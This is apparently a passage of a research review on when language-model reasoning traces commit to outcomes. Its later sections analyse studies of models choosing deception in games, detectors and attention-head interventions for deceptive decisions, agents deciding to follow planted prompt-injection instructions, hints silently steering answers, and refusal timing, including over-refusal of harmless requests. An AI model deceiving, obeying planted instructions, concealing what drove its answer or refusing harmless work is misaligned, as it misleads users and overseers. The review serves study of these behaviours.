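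We should also expect the sharp rise whenever the model has to calculate an answer. In the base-16 problem, a forced-answer curve would probably jump around sentence 41, when the model first reaches 19. The outcome curve has its biggest rise at sentence 13, and the outcome settles at sentence 73. A commitment boundary mostly shows when an answer becomes available, which can be long after that answer became likely or long before it is settled.

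Scalena and colleagues also tested the boundary by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems, shifting each chosen number by up to five. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary. They then forced an answer:

| Share of numbers corrupted | Same answer, corrupted before the boundary | Same answer, corrupted after the boundary |
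|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

They conclude that the later text has little or no effect on the answer. But the comparison changes both where the corruption falls and what other text the model has. When the corruption comes after the boundary, the model still has all the intact work before it, probably including several copies of the answer, whereas when it comes before, the model has no later text that could reveal the error. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers and keep the rest of the trace. Even with only half of the later numbers corrupted, the answer changed in 28% of runs, so the model was clearly using that text.

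Corruption tests also have a more general weakness, which is that accuracy can fall because the corruption changed a stated answer, not because it damaged the reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) corrupted the last third of worked solutions to school maths problems, which lowered a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 points. When Garcia first deleted only the sentence stating the final answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by just 4 points, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Garcia also placed a wrong final answer after correct reasoning. Models with 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer, while a 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong statement 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model about 1% of the time. Some of the damage in the commitment-boundary test may therefore come from corrupting an answer the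 model had just written.

### Where continuations succeed and forced answers fail

*The Detection–Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) used both methods on the same prefixes. Wang and Zhu cut each trace at every tenth of its length, then drew eight continuations and forced an answer at each cut. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, at least six of the eight continuations from the 10% mark were correct on 70% of the problems, while the forced answer at that mark was correct on only 34%.

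In one problem, f(x) = 2ˣ and the task is to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))). Applying f four times gives 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, so the answer is 256. At the 10% mark, all eight continuations ended in 256, but the forced answer was 4, the value after two of the four applications.

Forced answers failed on 208 of the roughly 350 problems that continuations solved, or about 59%. The paper's summary gives this rate as 42%, which is actually the share of all 500 problems, so it understates the gap.

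Wang and Zhu relate this gap to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes:

d(P, Q) = max over all sets A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

If A contains only the correct answer, it follows that

P_free(correct) − P_forced(correct) ≤ d(P_free, P_forced)

In the example, all eight continuations were correct, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The forced answer was wrong, so the distance between the two distributions is probably at least 0.69.

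The inequality doesn't explain anything, because it holds for any two ways of getting an answer, including asking a student before and after she has done the sums. Wang and Zhu argue that the added prompt pushes the model away from an answer it already holds internally. The wording of the prompt does matter a lot. Across five versions, forced answers from the same kind of prefix were correct between 5% and 41% of the time. But even the best version fell 39 percentage points short of the continuations, which had room to work through the problem before answering. In a sample of 100 problems, continuations from the 10% mark averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the base traces had left.

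The simplest explanation for the high success rate is that the model solved the problem again. It gets about 82% of these problems right from the prompt alone. The average of p(k) over randomly sampled traces has to equal that figure at every cut, so it would be high at the 10% mark even if the first tenth of each trace contained nothing useful.

Other results in the paper support the same reading. In a smaller test, about 90% of continuations from the 2% mark, roughly 60 tokens in, were already correct. When Wang and Zhu replaced 30% of the tokens in the prefixes with random ones, the success rate at the 10% mark fell by only 2.8 points. They take this as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but we would also expect it if the model didn't need the prefix. On the problems the model could solve, continuations from the 10% mark beat a majority vote of eight fresh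 runs by only 1.4 points. That figure is shaky, because elsewhere the paper gives the eight-run vote a lower score than a single run. We would need a proper restart control to separate what a prefix contributes from what the model can do without it.

The curve also falls late in the trace, from 81% at the halfway mark to 68% at the 90% mark. Wang and Zhu suggest that later reasoning disturbs answers that were already recoverable. But an outcome curve can't fall on average if the continuations follow the same rules as the base traces. Here they probably didn't, because the paper mentions a limit of twice the remaining length of the base trace, which leaves few tokens for continuations that start near the end.

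### Easy and hard questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of predicting a trace's final answer on two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The methods were forced answers, probes, and having another language model read each partial trace and name the answer the text pointed to, or abstain if it didn't point to one yet.

On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, probes and forced answers did well from the first steps, while the model reading the text caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easy questions performative, because the model is internally confident but writes as if it were still working out the answer. They call the reasoning on the hard questions genuine. The contrast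 was strong for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, where the model reading the text lagged somewhat behind the other two methods on the hard questions as well.

In one easy example, about the term "New World Order", the probe assigned over 90% probability to the final answer before the model had written any reasoning. Its confidence did not change as the model went through the four options three times. In another example, about Python syntax, the probe first favoured an answer that was correct for Python 2. It switched answers when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3.

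Boppana and colleagues also checked whether expressions of doubt reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. In those traces, 2.0% of the steps were reconsiderations, backtracking or sudden realisations, compared with 4.5% in the others. This suggests that doubt often reflects real uncertainty. But the claim in the paper's summary that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief is too strong, because they also occurred in the consistently confident traces at a little under half the rate. The team also found no consistent link between the timing of these steps and shifts in the probe's output.

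Boppana and colleagues did not resample because they considered it to take too much compute for models of this size. Wang and Zhu resampled GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA-Diamond, and at the 10% mark 82% of the continuations were correct, compared with 19% of the forced answers. On many of these questions, the model would reliably reach the correct answer but hadn't yet done the reasoning needed to state it. The low start of the curves on hard questions therefore doesn't mean that the final answers were still uncertain at that point. On easy questions the methods should mostly agree, because the model can state the answer without reasoning first.

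Even within one trace, answers to different questions can settle at different times. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a model play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against opponents with fixed strategies. After each sentence of reasoning, they forced the model to name the opponent's strategy and to choose between cooperating and defecting. The median point at which the strategy it named stopped changing ranged from 29% to 88% of the way through the trace, depending on the opponent's strategy. Its choice of action typically didn't stop changing until 98%.

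### Is the later text idle?

If a model already has its answer, the rest of the trace may be unnecessary. Many researchers have tried to save tokens by stopping early, and their results are a good test of whether the later text changes the answer.

Mo and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model for its answer every 64 tokens on 1,500 traces. In 736 of them, the model gave the same answer several times in a row and later abandoned it, and 84% of those traces still ended with the correct answer. On one problem, the model gave the answer 37 ten times in a row before reaching the correct answer, 46. A rule that stopped after three matching answers would have returned 37.

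Requiring more agreement reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When the rule required twelve matching answers, it saved 32% of the tokens, but about one stop in nine returned an answer that the trace later dropped. Of these 216 stops, 155 returned a wrong answer that the full trace would have corrected. Only 16 kept a correct answer that the model went on to lose, and in the other 45 the early and final answers were both wrong.

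Most individual checks still change nothing, though a few catch real errors. In *VERS*, a 1.7-billion-parameter model already had the right forced answer before 42.6% of the paragraphs in which it expressed doubt, and in 97% of those cases the check left the answer unchanged. *VERS* then steered the model away from such checks by altering its activations. On school maths problems, this cut token use by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by 3 to 7 points for models of every size tested. The method couldn't distinguish in advance between checks that would catch errors and checks that would change nothing.

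Scalena and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained probes to detect the commitment boundary. Stopping gpt-oss-20b at the first detection on MATH-500 saved 39% of the reasoning tokens and kept 89% of the full accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy. On a set of logic puzzles, the probe saved 6% of the tokens, while accuracy fell from 97% to 86%. Some of these losses probably come from probes that fired before the boundary, so they show that a boundary is much harder to find while the model is writing than in a finished trace, but don't prove that the text after the boundary matters.

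Later text can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. When Zhou and colleagues continued the reasoning from points where the forced answer was correct, 3.6% of the continuations ended with a wrong answer. This test can't show any benefit from continuing, because the answer is already right. To measure both effects, the team replayed traces with a stopping rule that used the correct answer to stop each trace at its best checkpoint. This raised accuracy by only 1.8 points for one model and 2.5 for another, so harmful overthinking was rare in these models.

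Accuracy often appears to fall as models reason for longer, and Zhou and colleagues traced most of this to a changing mix of problems. Models finish easy problems early and usually get them right, which leaves the hard ones. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the smaller model's unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points. Losing the traces that finished lowered it by 16.8 points, while better answers in the traces that continued raised it by 8.5.

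Wang and Zhu report a larger benefit from stopping early, up to 5.8 points on maths problems, which they attribute to keeping the model from overwriting correct answers. But after stopping the base trace, their method takes a vote among eight continuations. Each continuation reasons to its own end, so it could also overwrite a correct answer. Voting usually raises accuracy on its own, so the gain is weak evidence that the later text was harmful.

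### Disagreements about facts and about words

An answer can be recoverable at 10% of a trace even if the model commits near the middle. One claim is about where continuations end and the other about when the model can state the answer, so "settled" means something different in each. The findings about later text also only appear to conflict. Scalena and colleagues and Datta and colleagues locate their boundaries after reading the whole trace and find that little changes afterwards, whereas Mo and colleagues pick stopping points using only the text so far and find many later corrections. A researcher explaining a finished trace can use the first kind of boundary, but a system that has to decide when to stop can't.

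Other disagreements are about facts, and more data could resolve them. One is whether a short prefix already contains the answer or the model solves the problem again. Another is whether the model uses the information that a probe finds in its activations, which a probe's accuracy can't establish.

Researchers also disagree about what determines how early an answer appears. Boppana and colleagues find that it depends on the difficulty of the question, while Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. But Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning, the ones where Boppana and colleagues saw the clearest early answers. Running both analyses on the same unfiltered traces would show whether the findings still differ.

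## When does a reasoning trace become committed to deception?

Forced answers lag behind continuations on maths problems because the model usually has to work out the answer. Lying takes much less work, and a model that knows the truth can plan to hide it, reconsider and change its plan again. The question is therefore how long an honest and a deceptive ending both stay possible. In the largest study of this, Merrill and Srivastava resampled 100,000 traces from four models.

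### Five situations in which lying pays

| Situation | The model's role | What counts as deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Bluff | A card player who wins by getting rid of every card | Playing a card that doesn't match the announced rank |
| Maze Guide | A guide who sees the whole map and earns more if the explorer takes longer | Recommending a direction that isn't on a shortest path |
| Investment Advisor | An adviser paid by commission | Recommending the product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility |
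| Car Sales | A seller who knows the car's faults | Choosing to conceal the fault the buyer asks about |
| Offer Negotiation | A job candidate who wants higher pay | Falsely claiming to have a better offer elsewhere |

In one Bluff prompt, the model has to play 5s but holds two 4s, a 7, a 9 and an 11. It can be honest and play no cards, or it can put some down and call them 5s. The lie brings it closer to winning unless the opponent challenges.

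A program assigns these labels based on the game state and the model's action, so they are weak evidence of intent. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge that a guide counts as deceptive even if it recommends a longer route by mistake. The prompt lists the shortest directions, but small models can still make errors. In Car Sales, the label depends on whether the model selects the "disclose" or the "conceal" action, and the program doesn't check whether the message to the buyer matches that action.

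The paper's claim that its prompts never ask for deception is also true only in a narrow sense. The guide's stated goal is to earn money by keeping the explorer in the maze longer, which it can hardly do with honest directions. The seller and the job candidate choose from short menus that name the deceptive action, and lying is a normal part of Bluff. So the data show how models choose between honest and deceptive actions when deception is advantageous, but not whether they would come up with the idea of deceiving anyone unprompted.

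Merrill and Srivastava sampled several runs from each game state. When a state produced both honest and deceptive runs, they kept one of each as a matched pair, collecting about 2,500 pairs for each model in each situation. The two traces in a pair start from the same prompt, so only random sampling can explain why they ended differently. This procedure leaves out every state where all the sampled runs ended the same way, and the equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces don't reflect how often the models lie.

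### How often the curve jumps

Merrill and Srivastava estimated the chance of deception at 14 or 15 sentence boundaries per trace, chosen by a search for the largest rise, with 50 continuations at each. They define a deceptive commitment juncture as a boundary where

p̂(k) − p̂(k−1) > 0.3

and an honest one as a boundary where the difference is below −0.3. A step measured with 50 continuations has a standard error of up to 10 points, so the threshold is about three standard errors.

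| Model | Deceptive traces with a deceptive juncture | Average position | Honest traces with an honest juncture | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% | 67.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% | 66.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% | 52.5% |

The position is how far through the trace the first detected juncture falls, as a share of the trace's length. True first junctures may come earlier on average, because the search can miss a jump in the first half of the trace. All four models are small, and three of them were trained on output from the same larger model, so the table can't show how these rates change as models become more capable.

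Junctures alone don't show that GPT-OSS-20B moves into deception gradually while Qwen-7B does so abruptly, because the deception rate can rise by more than 30 points only from below 70%. If a model lies in 90% of runs from some state, the rate along a deceptive trace can rise by only 10 points, unless it falls first. Along an honest trace from the same state, the rate has to fall by 90 points, which leaves plenty of room for a juncture.

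The results for individual situations fit this explanation. In six of the 20 combinations of model and situation, more than 60% of honest traces contained an honest juncture, and in all six, fewer than 18% of deceptive traces contained a deceptive one. The pattern was reversed for Qwen-7B in the maze, where 81.8% of deceptive traces and 1.6% of honest ones contained a juncture. The paper doesn't report how often each model lied from the prompt alone, which would show how much of the difference comes from the starting rates.

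Between 42% and 84% of deceptive traces, depending on the model, had no deceptive juncture. There are several possible reasons:

- The chance of deception may have started too high to rise by 30 points.
- It may have risen gradually. Three steps of 20 points take a curve from 40% to 100% without a juncture.
- The search may have missed the jump, since it tested only some of the boundaries. Noise can also hide one.
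- The outcome may have stayed open until the end of the reasoning, so that the model settled it only when it wrote its action.

Merrill and Srivastava don't report how many traces belong to each group, so the share without a juncture isn't an estimate of how often commitment is gradual.

A juncture can leave the outcome unsettled. If the share of continuations that end in deception jumps from 20% to 55%, that point counts as a juncture, even though the other 45% end honestly. The paper's title, *The Point of No Return*, is therefore too strong for many junctures.

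### What happens at a juncture

In the trace that Merrill and Srivastava examine most closely, a model playing Bluff spends several sentences weighing tactics. It writes that waiting longer before revealing may be beneficial. The next sentence begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is" and moves to a concrete deceptive plan. The chance of deception rises sharply at that sentence.

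The other examples are similar. A maze guide considers several ways to delay the explorer and then concludes that going right seems reasonable. An adviser goes back and forth between the investor's interests and the commission, then decides to recommend the product that pays more. In each case, the curve jumps where the model states its choice.

These sentences resemble sentence 3 in the car example, where the seller states what the reply will be. The chance of a lie naturally rises once the model has written that it will lie, so the jump isn't evidence of an earlier, hidden turning point. The height of the curve just before the jump is more useful because it shows how open the outcome still was.

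That height also determines how well a proposed remedy would work. Merrill and Srivastava suggest deleting the commitment sentence and letting the model continue from the text before it, which takes less compute than starting again. But the new continuation would be deceptive with probability p(k−1), which can be almost 70% even before a juncture.

### Do people see the same turning points?

Two checks with paid online workers tested whether the junctures make sense to human readers. Each used 100 examples with five workers per example.

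In one check, workers read snippets of reasoning and predicted whether the model would act honestly or deceptively, or said it was unclear. Some snippets stopped just before the juncture and others included it. The majority predicted deception for 26.1% of the shorter snippets and 78.7% of the longer ones. This is good evidence that the juncture sentences usually reveal the decision. Adding an ordinary sentence from the same part of the trace instead would have shown how much any extra sentence helps.

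In the other check, workers read the reasoning and marked the earliest sentence where the decision became clear. In 34.2% of responses, they answered that there was no clear decision yet. When the majority chose a sentence, it matched the detected juncture 96.8% of the time.

That figure makes agreement look stronger than it was overall. The breakdown by model implies that it comes from 63 examples in which most readers agreed on a turning point, and in 61 of them they chose the sentence that resampling found. In another 32 of the 100 examples, the majority saw no clear decision, and the remaining five were apparently ties. Only about half of the 500 individual responses named the sentence that resampling found.

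People still did better here than the language models that Du and colleagues asked to find consequential steps in maths traces. A likely reason is that a deceptive choice is often stated in plain words, whereas the wording of a maths step may not show that it changes the outcome.

### Predicting a juncture

If a program could recognise junctures while a model was writing, it could intervene before the model acted. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four of the situations and tested them on the fifth. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen juncture higher than a randomly chosen boundary that isn't a juncture. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

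| Information the classifier used | AUROC for deceptive junctures, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Words in the latest sentence | 0.48–0.54 |
| Words in the whole prefix | 0.47–0.53 |
| Activations | 0.65–0.71 |
| Attention patterns | 0.64–0.73 |
| Attention patterns and compressed activations | 0.70–0.76 |

The word-based classifiers, which counted single words and pairs of words, failed because the vocabulary changes with the situation. Commitment sentences in Investment Advisor often contain "commission" and "risk", while those in Car Sales contain "conceal" and "revealing". Merrill and Srivastava conclude that commitment shows up in the model's internal dynamics and not in surface text. But their human readers recognised many junctures from text alone, so a better text classifier, such as another language model, might also transfer well.

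The attention measures record how much the end of each sentence attends to that sentence compared with earlier text, and how sharply this changes from one boundary to the next. The changes were among the most useful measures. They may reflect commitment, but could also partly reflect position, since junctures tend to come late and attention depends on how much text there is to attend to. The paper doesn't test this with a classifier given only the position and length of each sentence.

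Even the best scores are too low for a practical alarm. Suppose 3% of boundaries are junctures and the classifier's outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, one for junctures and one for the rest. At an AUROC of 0.75, a threshold that catches half of the junctures would also flag about 17% of the other boundaries, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

### Changing the choice from inside

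To test whether the model uses such signals, Merrill and Srivastava intervened on its attention heads. They took a prefix ending just before a deceptive juncture, the deceptive sentence that followed, and an honest continuation of the same prefix. They then ran the model on the deceptive sentence while replacing the activations of selected heads with those from the honest continuation, and measured how much the average probability of the deceptive sentence's tokens fell.

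They chose the heads using Bluff alone. The sets contained 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. In the other situations, these replacements lowered the token probability by 31% to 77%, depending on the model. Making the same replacements in an equal number of random heads lowered it by 3% to 29%.

Part of this drop comes from inserting activations from any other text. When the researchers used activations from deceptive sentences in unrelated traces, the probability fell by 19% to 21% in the three distilled models and by 69% in GPT-OSS-20B. Honest activations had lowered it by 77% in GPT-OSS-20B, so most of the effect in that model didn't depend on an honest source.

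The measure also covers only one exact sentence, so activations from a different continuation could make that sentence less likely while leaving the model just as likely to lie in other words. A stronger control would take the replacement activations from another deceptive continuation of the same prefix.

One experiment avoids this problem by measuring actual behaviour. For Qwen-7B, Merrill and Srivastava calculated the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at the selected heads, then added it to those heads' activations while the model wrote its next 50 tokens. They used ten prefixes per situation, all of which ended just before a juncture and had a high chance of leading to deception. The average deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the heads affect whether the model deceives, though the effect is modest and comes from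 one small model.

### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Other evidence suggests that deception is easier to disturb than honesty. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models everyday dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the narrator for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the narrator a raise. Models were more honest when they reasoned before recommending an option than when they answered at once, and honesty generally increased with the length of the reasoning.

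Yuan and colleagues then sampled five reasoning traces per dilemma. Deceptive recommendations changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The same happened when the researchers reworded the dilemma or added noise to the activations during reasoning. They infer that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the model's internal space.

The resampling result doesn't support that inference, because the result follows from the models being mostly honest. In two independent runs on the same dilemma, a deceptive answer followed by an honest one is exactly as likely as the reverse. Changes in each direction are therefore equally common on average, but deceptive answers are rarer, so a larger share of them change. If models are honest in 80% of runs, deceptive answers must change four times as often as honest ones, whatever the models' internal geometry.

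A similar objection applies to rewording and noise, because any disturbance that randomly changes some answers will tend to change a larger share of the rarer kind. Noise mostly had no clear effect when the models answered without reasoning.

Another test is fairer because it compares equal numbers of traces that moved toward honesty and toward deception. Yuan and colleagues forced the model to answer after every sentence and found that runs of consecutive deceptive answers were shorter than runs of honest ones. Traces that ended in deception also took longer to reach a stable answer. But asking the model to reason often made its forced answer honest before it had written anything, so some of the longer honest runs began before the reasoning did.

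The most direct test of the geometry gave mixed results. The researchers moved in small steps between the internal states of two traces with the same recommendation, checking whether the model still favoured that recommendation along the way. Olmo-3-7B favoured it throughout every path between honest traces, but throughout only 49.7% of paths between deceptive ones. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure for paths between deceptive traces was 83.9%. In Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, honest and deceptive paths differed only after the researchers added noise.

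Yuan and colleagues also had another language model read traces from Gemma-3-27B, cut off before the decision, and predict the recommendation. It was right for about 97% of the honest traces and 53% of the deceptive ones. The sample was balanced and it wrongly predicted deception for only about 3% of the honest traces, so about 95% of its predictions of deception were correct. About half of the deceptive endings were therefore predictable from the text, although they describe the 53% as no better than chance. The other half looked honest, which fits the difficulty that human readers had just before a juncture.

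The two papers' main findings are compatible because they resample from different points. Yuan and colleagues restart from the prompt, while Merrill and Srivastava keep the reasoning up to a cut. A lie can therefore be unlikely to happen again in a fresh run, even if it was settled by the end of its own trace. In the car example, a seller that has lied would be honest in 60% of fresh runs, but in none of the continuations that start after sentence 3.

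It is still an open question whether deception is less stable than honesty once a model has reached it. Resampling alone can't answer this, because a prefix with a 90% chance of deception and one with a 90% chance of honesty both end in the opposite outcome in 10% of continuations. A researcher could instead apply the same noise to both kinds of prefix and see which probability moves further. The matched traces should contain many suitable prefixes, but neither paper reports such a test.

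## Do outcomes settle at one point or gradually?

Merrill and Srivastava found a jump of more than 30 points in 16% to 58% of deceptive traces, depending on the model. Other studies report that outcomes settle gradually, but some of them describe averages over many traces, so individual traces could still contain jumps.

### Averages hide jumps

Suppose a model writes about 100 sentences of reasoning and lies in half of all runs. In a sudden version, the chance of a lie stays at 50% until one sentence moves it to 0% or 100%, and that sentence is equally likely to come anywhere in the reasoning. In a gradual version, every sentence moves the chance up or down by 5 percentage points until it reaches 0% or 100%.

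Now take only the runs that end in a lie and look at them after 20 sentences:

| | Sudden version | Gradual version |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the curves | 60% | 60% |
| Runs already at 100% | 20% | About 5% |
| Runs at exactly 50% | 80% | About 18% |
| Largest step so far | 50 points in a fifth of the runs, none in the rest | 5 points |

In the sudden version, a fifth of the curves are at 100% and the rest are at 50%, so the average is 60%. In the gradual version, 20 steps of 5 points give a variance of 20 × 0.05² = 0.05, so the earlier formula for selected traces also gives an average of 0.5 + 0.05/0.5 = 60%. The average curves up to this point are therefore not enough to tell the two models apart.

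Single traces can distinguish sudden from gradual settling. If outcomes settle suddenly, the values at a given cut bunch at the starting and final levels. The confidence values in the commitment-boundary study by Scalena and colleagues bunch this way, but they come from forced answers. A trace's largest step accounts for 100% of its squared movement if the outcome settles suddenly, but only a few percent on average if it settles gradually.

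Both tests need closely spaced cuts. With 25 sentences between cuts, the gradual version would typically move about 25 points from one cut to the next. Both tests also need many continuations, because even with 100 at each cut, the error in each estimate is as large as the 5-point steps. Aligning the traces at their largest jumps before averaging doesn't solve this, because noise produces a largest jump even in a flat curve.

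If an average curve rises steeply between two cuts, many traces must have moved there, because averaging can't create a jump. Bulut cites a study by Ballon and colleagues in which commitment rises steadily as the prefix gets longer. This pattern alone would fit either gradual change within each trace or sudden jumps at different points in different traces.

### When an agent decides to follow a planted instruction

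An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as email or banking software. An outsider may plant an instruction in the data the agent reads, and the agent may follow or ignore it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked in *The Window Is in the Reasoning* whether the agent's choice is already fixed when it reads the instruction or forms afterwards.

They used simulated tasks, so they could restore everything exactly as it was when the agent first read the planted instruction. From each of these points, they ran the rest of the episode eight times with the model's reasoning mode off and four times with it on.

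Let p(s) be the chance that the agent follows the instruction from starting point s, and let ȳ be the average of p(s) over all starting points. If we score each run as 1 or 0, the variance of the outcomes is ȳ(1 − ȳ), or ȳ − ȳ². Adding and subtracting the average of p² splits this into two parts:

ȳ − ȳ² = (average of p² − ȳ²) + (ȳ − average of p²)

The first bracket is the variance of p between starting points. Since ȳ is the average of p, the second bracket is the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance among runs from the same starting point. Jia and colleagues measure the part that is fixed on reading as a share of the total:

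V = (variance of p between starting points) / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

Suppose the agent follows the instruction 90% of the time from half of the starting points and 10% of the time from the other half. The average is 50%, so the total variance is 0.25. The variance between starting points is 0.4² = 0.16, so V is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. The remaining 36% of the variance arises after reading. If the starting point always determined the outcome, V would be 1.

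The researchers subtract the expected sampling noise, which would otherwise inflate V.

Across 518 starting points, V for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.91 without reasoning to 0.62 with it (95% interval for the fall: 0.22 to 0.38). The share of starting points from which runs disagreed rose from 7% to 28%. The two modes normally use different sampling settings, but this doesn't explain the fall, since giving the non-reasoning mode the reasoning mode's settings changed V by only 0.01 on the banking tasks.

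Some fall in V is unsurprising, because reasoning adds many random draws between reading and acting. But V isn't always high without reasoning. It was 0.53 for a small Nemotron model, 0.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.25 for SmolLM3-3B. With reasoning, it was 0.30 for Nemotron, 0.39 for Gemini and still 0.25 for SmolLM3, though the change for Gemini could be due to chance. All of these models started from histories that Qwen3-8B had written without reasoning, which may not resemble the situations they would have reached on their own.

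### The determined share

To see when the rest of the variance disappears, Jia and colleagues cut the reasoning at 30%, 50% and 70% of its length and drew four continuations from each cut. They did this only for starting points whose runs had produced different outcomes.

Let q be the chance that the agent follows the instruction after a given prefix. Runs from one starting point have different prefixes, so q varies between them. The variance split applies again, with prefixes in place of starting points. The determined share is the fraction of the remaining variance that the prefix has already fixed:

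D(f) = (sum of the variances of q within each starting point) / (sum of p(1 − p))

f is the fraction of the reasoning that the prefix contains, and both sums run over the starting points. D is 0 before the reasoning begins and reaches 1 when the outcome is certain from every prefix.

| Model and tasks | D at 30% | D at 50% | D at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, banking | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, team chat | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
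| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.66 |

The total share of variance fixed by a given cut is V + (1 − V) × D, where V is the share fixed on reading and D is the share of the remainder fixed by that cut. For Qwen3-8B on banking tasks, this total rises from 0.66 on reading to 0.78, 0.84 and 0.87 at the three cuts. So by the middle of the reasoning, most outcomes are predictable in principle, but much of that predictability comes from differences between the starting points.

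Jia and colleagues conclude that the decision forms gradually. This describes the average well, but D, like an average curve, can hide differences between runs. A value of 0.36 could mean that 36% of runs are completely settled and the rest haven't moved, or that nearly all runs have moved part of the way. In the lying example, D after 20 sentences is 0.05/0.25 = 0.20 in both versions.

With four continuations per cut, the single traces also can't show whether outcomes settle at one point or gradually. Suppose each outcome has a 50% chance at the start. If 36% of prefixes were settled and the rest were still at 50%, all four continuations would agree about 44% of the time. If the true chances were instead spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, which also gives a D of 0.36, all four would agree about 42% of the time. A hundred continuations from each prefix would easily distinguish the two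 cases.

The late rise in Qwen3-14B is more informative, because an average rises steeply only when many traces change in the same stretch. D barely changes between 30% and 50% of the reasoning, then doubles by 70%. But the stretch from 50% to 70% is a fifth of the reasoning, so a trace could change there in one jump or in many small steps.

Another score from the same continuations, the AUROC for predicting which of two runs from the same starting point followed the instruction, also casts some doubt on the timing. For Qwen3-14B it is 0.78, 0.94 and 0.93 at the three cuts, which puts the main change before the halfway mark. We would expect the two measures to rise more or less together if the estimates were exact, but 32 starting points are too few to tell which one gives the better timing.

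The agents often noticed the planted instruction long before they decided what to do about it. On the banking tasks, most runs that followed the instruction discussed it early in the reasoning, but so did nearly half of the runs that didn't follow it. An early mention is therefore a weak predictor of the outcome.

### A hint that works through many sentences

Macar and colleagues report more direct evidence of gradual change. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

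They then removed the hint from the prompt and kept the reasoning. For every sentence in the trace, they placed the text up to that sentence after the unhinted question and drew 100 continuations. The model could no longer see the hint, so any remaining effect had to come through the wording of the reasoning.

The hinted answer became more likely as the transplanted text got longer, usually without a spike at any one sentence. The researchers plotted ten of the traces individually, so the gradual rise isn't just an effect of averaging. In their March 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues went further and said there was no single pivot point. The paper's "usually" is safer because they don't report the largest step in each trace, and with 100 continuations per cut, a step of 10 or 15 percentage points is hard to tell from noise.

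We should expect the curves to rise in any case. The rule that they shouldn't drift on average doesn't apply here, because all the traces ended in the hinted answer, and a model with the hint wrote them while one without it continued them. The shape of the rise is more interesting, but it could also depend on how the traces were selected. The researchers left out traces that openly mentioned the professor's view, and the curves for those traces might have jumped at the mention.

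Their explanation is that the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to go back and check. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint. Skipping these checks could make a wrong answer more likely without any single sentence that a reader could identify as the turning point.

### Refusals that are fixed early

The evidence suggests that refusals settle much earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones that can look suspicious. They sampled eight traces per request, cut each trace at every fifth of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. Four classifiers then judged whether each response was a refusal.

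The researchers measure how open the outcome is after each prefix as 4q(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the eight responses sampled from that prefix that refuse. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. If every response had a 50% chance of refusing, the average would be 0.875, because eight responses often split unevenly by chance. When the reasoning trace was cut 20% of the way through, the average was already below 0.2 for every model, and it fell further at later cuts.

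A value of 0.2 would result if each prefix had about a 6% chance of leading to the other outcome, or if 23% of prefixes could still lead to either outcome with equal probability and the rest were settled. In both cases, most outcomes in this test are settled by the first cut.

The request itself may largely determine the outcome. Qwen3-8B complied with about 87% of the harmful requests and refused about 6% of the harmless ones. Even if every request of one kind had the same chance of refusal, these rates would give an average of only about 0.29 before the model had written anything. The first fifth of the reasoning could therefore have contributed little. This argument is weaker for Phi-4-Reasoning, which refused 38.5% of the harmless requests and complied with 47.3% of the harmful ones. For that model, either the particular request or the early reasoning must determine whether it refuses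 or complies.

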